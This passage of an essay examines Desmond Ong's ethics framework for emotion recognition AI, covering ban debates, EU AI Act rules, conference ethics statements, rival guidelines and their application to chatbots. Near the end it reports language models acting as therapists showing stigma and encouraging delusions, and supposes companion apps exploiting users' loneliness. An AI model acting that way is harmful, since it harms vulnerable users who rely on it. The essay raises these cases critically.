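Ong wants ethics to show people what they should do with a technology as well as what they should not, and he doesn't propose banning any use. By contrast, the AI Now Institute demanded a ban in 2019 that would cover hiring and probably grading. The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 went further in *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), its report on the Chinese market, and called for a ban on developing, selling and using emotion recognition. Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey, whose 2021 paper Ong recommends on theories of emotion, doubt that some of these systems should be built. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that researchers could refuse to design them.

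Part of the case for a ban is that the technology doesn't work well enough, an argument that would weaken if the technology improved. Improvement would not weaken the argument from power, because an employer that could read its employees' feelings accurately would have even more control over them than one that often guessed wrong.

The main argument against a general ban is that it would also stop uses that help the Emoter, such as in therapy. Chowdhary and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about emotional states improved students' achievement and motivation. Researchers who oppose a blanket ban in education similarly argue that a program that offers a confused pupil a hint is very different from a camera that reports her to the teacher.

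That distinction is fair, but a program seldom needs a camera to give the hint. A maths program can infer from a pupil's wrong answers that she is stuck, without collecting data about her face or voice. A ban in schools would therefore probably sacrifice less than its opponents fear, and pupils have little power to refuse the technology. Workers have little power to refuse it either, which justifies a ban at work, with exceptions for safety and medical treatment. The case for a ban is weaker in banks and shops, where customers who know about the system can usually go elsewhere and rules like Ong's are more likely to work.

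### The law in the EU in December 2026

The EU has set a similar limit. *Article 5* of its AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the ban unchanged.

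Recital 44 of the Act justifies the prohibition partly by the technology's "limited reliability", as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, according to the text that the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces. Better accuracy would therefore remove only part of the justification.

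The school in Ong's example would now be breaking EU law. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur includes a system that monitors students' attention and one that tracks call-centre employees' anger among its examples of banned systems. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so employers may not read applicants' emotions either. Employers may still detect a driver's or pilot's fatigue, because the AI Act doesn't count physical states as emotions.

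Customers get less protection than workers. As Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains, a call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions but not its workers'. Both voices are on the same call, so the software has to analyse only the customer's.

Ong's bank therefore falls outside the ban, but since 2 August 2026 it has had to tell customers that it is using emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* specifies that this notice need not include the system's purpose. A sign reading "emotion recognition in use" could therefore satisfy Article 50, but Ong would also require the bank to explain what it does with the data. Data protection law covers part of what Ong requires, because it still obliges organisations to tell people why they are processing their data.

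The rules are weakest on public surveillance. The ban doesn't cover it, and under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the duty to inform people doesn't apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. These systems must have safeguards for people's rights, but a traveller whose face the police analyse may never find out.

The European Union has postponed its stricter rules for high-risk systems such as the bank's until 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives companies a reason to install emotion recognition early and avoid significant changes to it. The EU also relaxed a general duty that resembles Ong's quality assurance. Companies previously had to ensure that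 their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But in early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that none had announced any enforcement action.

The Act also defines emotion recognition more narrowly than Ong's framework does. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, while Ong also includes language. Global Workplace Law & Policy applies the Act's definition to the ban, and on that reading an employer may not infer an employee's anger from her voice but may infer it from the wording of her emails. Both practices intrude on her privacy, and the emails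 may well reveal more.

The Act's "provider" and "deployer" (the draft's "user") correspond roughly to Ong's Developer and Operator. As in the draft, a deployer that changes a system's purpose can become its provider. Ong's bank probably would if it modified its customer-service software to predict creditworthiness. Under the high-risk rules, the original supplier must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Ong wants similar cooperation when an Operator takes a system into a new setting, but under the Act a Developer who refuses can be fined.

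## How was the framework received, and does it cover chatbots?

Affective computing researchers welcomed the framework, and Ong later helped write ethics rules for their main conference. It is much harder to find signs that companies changed what they built or sold because of it.

A few months after winning ACII's best paper award, Ong told NUS Computing that many people had appreciated the paper and that it had put him in touch with researchers at Microsoft, Google and other companies. But he did not name any company that had adopted the framework, and he acknowledged that companies had no incentive to adopt it.

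Ong also sits on the ethics committee behind a set of guidelines for "empathic AI". The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* lists him with Alan Cowen, who is chief executive of the emotion AI company Hume AI, as well as a former research director of Affectiva and the founder of Google's Empathy Lab. The committee gave Ong a way to influence people who build these systems, but a company that sells emotion AI also helped shape the guidelines for it. The list of members doesn't show whether any company follows them.

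### From the paper to conference rules

Ong suggested in his paper that conferences could require an ethical analysis with each submission, and ACII did so within a year. From 2022, its submission form had a compulsory field for discussing the ethical impact of the work. ACII's paper template (2022) also "highly" recommended an ethical impact statement in the paper itself, in a passage that Ong added on 15 March 2022. In their report on the meeting, *10th International Conference on Affective Computing and Intelligent Interaction (ACII)*, Klein and Campano call the statement a required section, but only the field on the form was compulsory. ACII (2023) kept the same rule.

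Ong helped put the requirement into practice, but his paper may not have caused it. The large AI conference NeurIPS had introduced impact statements in 2020, as *Editorial policy fostering learning about research ethics* (2024) recounts. Affective computing researchers had also considered a similar requirement. According to Blueskeye's *Ethics in Affective Computing*, a first-hand account on a company blog, some of them met the editors of the field's main journal after ACII 2019 to discuss making researchers declare that they had obtained their data ethically and with an ethics board's approval. The editors didn't adopt the idea, partly because they feared excluding researchers who worked under less strict oversight.

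Ong's influence is easier to trace at FG, a conference on automatic face and gesture recognition that introduced its own requirement in 2025. In its guidelines, FG 2025 (2025) credits a document that ACII prepared in 2023, thanks Ong as one of eight people who worked on it, and lists his framework among its inspirations. FG also avoided the problem that had worried the journal editors by letting researchers without an ethics board's approval explain why they didn't need it.

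The FG rule is stricter than ACII's was in 2022. Every paper must contain a statement between a paragraph and a page long, and reviewers may reject a paper if its benefits and precautions don't outweigh serious risks. But FG counts the benefits of the research in general, while Ong counts only benefits to the Emoter. Research on a hiring tool that helps employers could therefore pass FG's test but fail Ong's.

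The practice has continued to spread. ICMI's *28th ACM International Conference on Multimodal Interaction* requires a "Safe and Responsible Innovation Statement" with every submission in 2026. ACII's own current rule is less clear. AAAC's *ACII 2025* allowed an extra page for the ethical impact statement but didn't describe the statement as compulsory. The 2026 call for papers, circulated by Olugbade (2026), doesn't mention the statement and refers researchers to the conference website for submission guidelines.

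Iren, Yildirim and Shingjergji (2023) analysed the statements in 70 papers accepted at ACII in *Ethical Risks, Concerns, and Practices of Affective Computing*, to learn which risks researchers saw and how they tried to reduce them. This kind of study can show what researchers worry about, but not whether the rule changed how they did their research. Klein and Campano describe one group at the 2022 meeting that had built video filters to hide the tremors of people with Parkinson's disease. The group acknowledged that people could use the same filters to misrepresent themselves. Recognising that risk is useful, but it won't stop anyone from misusing the filters. The conference's rules also don't reach most Operators, because an employer that buys emotion recognition for job interviews, for example, never submits a paper to ACII.

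### Twelve guidelines from the same conference

Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues also presented guidelines at ACII in 2021, as Ong did. Their paper, *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, proposed twelve, grouped under four factors that affect risk. Seven of the nine researchers worked at Microsoft, and another was Rosalind Picard, whose 1997 book gave affective computing its name. The last column below shows where Ong's framework would probably place the responsibility.

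| Factor | What the guidelines ask for | Responsible party in Ong's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Don't treat predictions as the truth; describe the system in specific language; explain its purpose and limits | Developer for the limits, Operator for informing Emoters |
| Consent | Ask people to opt in before measuring anything; make sure they understand; let them refuse without losing important opportunities | Operator |
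| Calibration | Train on representative data; allow for differences between people; let users give feedback to customise the system | Developer, with data from the Operator |
| Contingency | Let people delete measurements; give them a channel for feedback; detect data unlike the training data | Operator for deletion and feedback, Developer for detection |

These guidelines protect the Emoter better than Ong's in at least two ways. Unlike Ong, Hernandez and colleagues say explicitly that people must be able to refuse without losing access to "consequential opportunities". Their deletion rule also clearly covers emotion measurements, while it is unclear whether Ong's does.

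They also suggest making claims that are easier to check. A car could report "closed eyes" instead of "drowsiness", and a program that sorts images could use "downturned mouth" instead of "sad person". This avoids much of the difficulty of proving what somebody feels.

Hernandez and colleagues are weakest on the question Ong concentrates on. They acknowledge that the experts who develop emotion recognition usually don't control how it is used, especially when a company sells it as a service for others to build into their products. They recommend closer contact and better communication between the companies. Ong's rule for contract negotiations is more useful here because it gives each company something definite to do.

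Hernandez and colleagues also concede that job applicants can't easily refuse emotion recognition. They propose that employers might use it to help interviewers conduct better interviews instead of using it to select candidates. But an applicant who dislikes the camera still has to accept it or give up the job, so the proposal doesn't satisfy their own guideline.

### What a review made of the framework

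Katirai's (2023) literature review, *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies*, is probably the fullest outside discussion of Ong's framework. Katirai began with 1,455 articles and kept 43 that dealt with the ethics of emotion recognition. This literature contained five sets of guidelines, including Ong's, Cowie's and that of Hernandez and colleagues. Katirai divided them into 57 items and grouped these under 13 themes.

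A defined scope for the technology's use is the only theme that appears in all five sets of guidelines. This agrees with Ong's view that a fixed purpose may matter most, but it casts doubt on the claim that the idea was unfamiliar, at least to people who write such guidelines. The theme is also broader than Ong's principle, because it includes advice against using emotion recognition to assess people and advice to use it only where the user clearly benefits.

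Katirai's table lists Ong under six themes, but not under transparency or consent, although both appear in his sub-principles. The counts for the 13 themes add up to exactly 57, so Katirai apparently placed each item under only one theme. Ong covers privacy, consent and data ownership in a single sub-principle, which Katirai discusses under privacy. Ong's sub-principle on transparency is that Developers should disclose what their systems can't do, so it probably went under "recognizing limitations". Someone who read only the table could wrongly conclude that Ong had ignored consent.

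The table also omits Ong's main contribution, which is to specify who owes each duty. Katirai divides the duties by project stage, design or implementation, rather than by responsible party. For example, Katirai lists privacy under design, whereas Ong assigns it to the Operator. Elsewhere Katirai cites Ong briefly, on the small number of emotions that systems recognise and on the pressures that prevent workers from consenting freely. FG 2025 lists his paper without discussing it. Researchers seem to have cited the framework in passing more often than they have examined it closely.

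### Exposed or misjudged

Katirai reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion than Ong, partly because of a dilemma. If emotion recognition works, it can reveal feelings that people want to keep to themselves, and if it doesn't, others may judge them on false information. Katirai argues that this calls the whole pursuit of the technology into question.

One system can easily cause harm through both correct and incorrect labels. Suppose an employer's software correctly labels one worker as depressed and gives another the same label by mistake. The first has lost her privacy, and the second may lose a promotion. Making the software more accurate would help the second worker but also expose depressed colleagues it had missed.

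Ong's two pillars offer a reply. The Developer's duty to prove validity is meant to prevent misjudgement, and the Operator's duties on purpose, consent and deletion are meant to prevent exposure. This reply is strongest when only the person whose emotions the system reads sees the result. If a woman tracks her mood on her own phone and the data stays there, she reveals nothing to anyone else and can ignore a reading that seems wrong. Hernandez and colleagues recommend this as the default. The reply is much weaker when the result goes to someone with power over her, such as a manager.

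Katirai also argues from rights, claiming that emotion recognition violates privacy by its nature because it captures intimate information. This seems too strong, since people can choose to share such information, as the woman with the mood app does. Katirai's argument from consequences is that bad science may cancel out the promised benefits. For example, an app meant to help autistic children recognise emotions might teach them the wrong labels. That is a serious objection to a bad app, but it doesn't rule out every use. Judging the app would require measuring how often it was wrong and what the children learned without it.

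The charge of "ethics washing" is harder for Ong to answer. Drawing on earlier work, Katirai warns that companies can use ethical principles as branding and so distract from the need for firm laws. Some of Ong's recommendations could be used this way. Ong recommends appointing a consumer advocate, as well as an engineer to challenge the system's design throughout development. A company could appoint both, overrule them, and still mention them in its marketing.

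Other parts of the framework are harder to fake because outsiders can check them. A buyer can insist on test results that cover its own customers. A Regulator can audit the system, or require advertisements to state whose faces the Developer used for training. Ong asks for all of these checks, so he isn't proposing ethics as a substitute for law. But until a law requires them, a company can adopt only the easier parts of his framework.

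### Who is responsible when a chatbot reads emotions?

Like Ong's framework, Katirai's review excludes AI that simulates emotion. It also excludes systems that recognise emotion from text. Chatbots can do both. When OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT in May 2024, a presenter showed it his face, and it told him he seemed in a great mood and asked why. Ong's definition covers this even though ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than an emotion recognition product. The definition includes language, so it also covers a chatbot that infers sadness from a typed message.

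It is less obvious who owes the duties. Suppose a traveller tells a chatbot that she has missed her flight and will miss her father's funeral. If she is using an AI company's own app, that company is both Developer and Operator. But if a travel firm built the assistant on the same model, the travel firm is the Operator and the AI company is only the Developer.

The travel firm wanted an assistant that could change bookings. It may never have thought about emotions, so it wouldn't have asked for proof that the model recognises them correctly. The AI company can't test the model on the customers of every firm that uses it. Ong relies on the two parties to deal with this during contract negotiations, but here neither has a reason to raise the subject. If the travel firm also retrains the model to sound warmer, it takes on some of the Developer's responsibility because it has modified the system.

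Ong's demand for a fixed purpose also fits general chatbots poorly, since people use them for almost anything. A workable version might instead specify what the Operator may do with an inferred emotion. The travel firm could let its assistant respond gently to the distressed traveller but forbid it to store the inference or use it to set prices, which would make charging her more for sounding desperate a clear breach.

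The framework is also hard to apply to private users. Suppose a man pastes his girlfriend's messages into a chatbot and asks whether she is angry with him. He is the Operator because he receives the answer and acts on it, and she is an Emoter who doesn't know her messages are being analysed. Ong wrote the Operator's duties with organisations in mind, and the man can hardly be expected to run a monitoring programme or train staff. The AI company would therefore have to take on most of these duties, perhaps by having the chatbot offer several explanations for a curt message and suggest asking her.

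### Affection that needs no recognition

Ong's framework covers chatbot replies that depend on an inferred emotion, even though he excludes emotional expression from it. Such a reply is a decision based on what the AI infers about a person, and the Operator is responsible for these decisions even when it delegates them to AI. If a companion app infers that a user is lonely and exploits this to sell her a subscription, its Operator has failed in its duties to her.

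But the framework doesn't apply if the app tells every user that it missed them, because the app hasn't recognised anybody's emotions. A lonely user may still become attached to it. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar, in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, similarly treat people's attachment to digital devices as a separate development from the rise of affective computing. The framework also can't be used to judge whether "I missed you" is acceptable, since Ong left deception out of its scope.

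Hernandez and colleagues had already warned of this problem at ACII in 2021. They said that people might rely on an emotional support app instead of a trained counsellor, and that a toy could use emotion recognition to keep a child playing. Ong had imagined something similar. In another feature by NUS Computing, he describes a home assistant that predicts from a calendar full of meetings that its owner will come home irritable, then plays soothing music and orders her favourite food to change her mood.

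Ong's framework mainly concerns detecting emotion. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) has a broader scope and distinguishes detection, elicitation and interaction. A chatbot can elicit affection with one message, while a user may come to depend on it over months of interaction.

Ong has since studied these subjects. He has co-written work on AI-generated empathy, and in a 2025 study he and his colleagues tested language models as therapists. The models' replies showed stigma towards people with some mental illnesses and sometimes encouraged delusions. Newer models may do better, but a chatbot could still recognise a user's despair and give a harmful reply, so developers need to test replies as well as emotion recognition.

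Provable Beneficence could be extended to cover this, because it already concerns whether the Emoter ends up better off. A Developer could randomly give some volunteers a companion app and compare them with the rest after six months. The Developer would need to ask how lonely they felt and how often they saw their friends, as well as whether they liked the app. If it measured only how long people talked to the chatbot, it would count dependence as a success.
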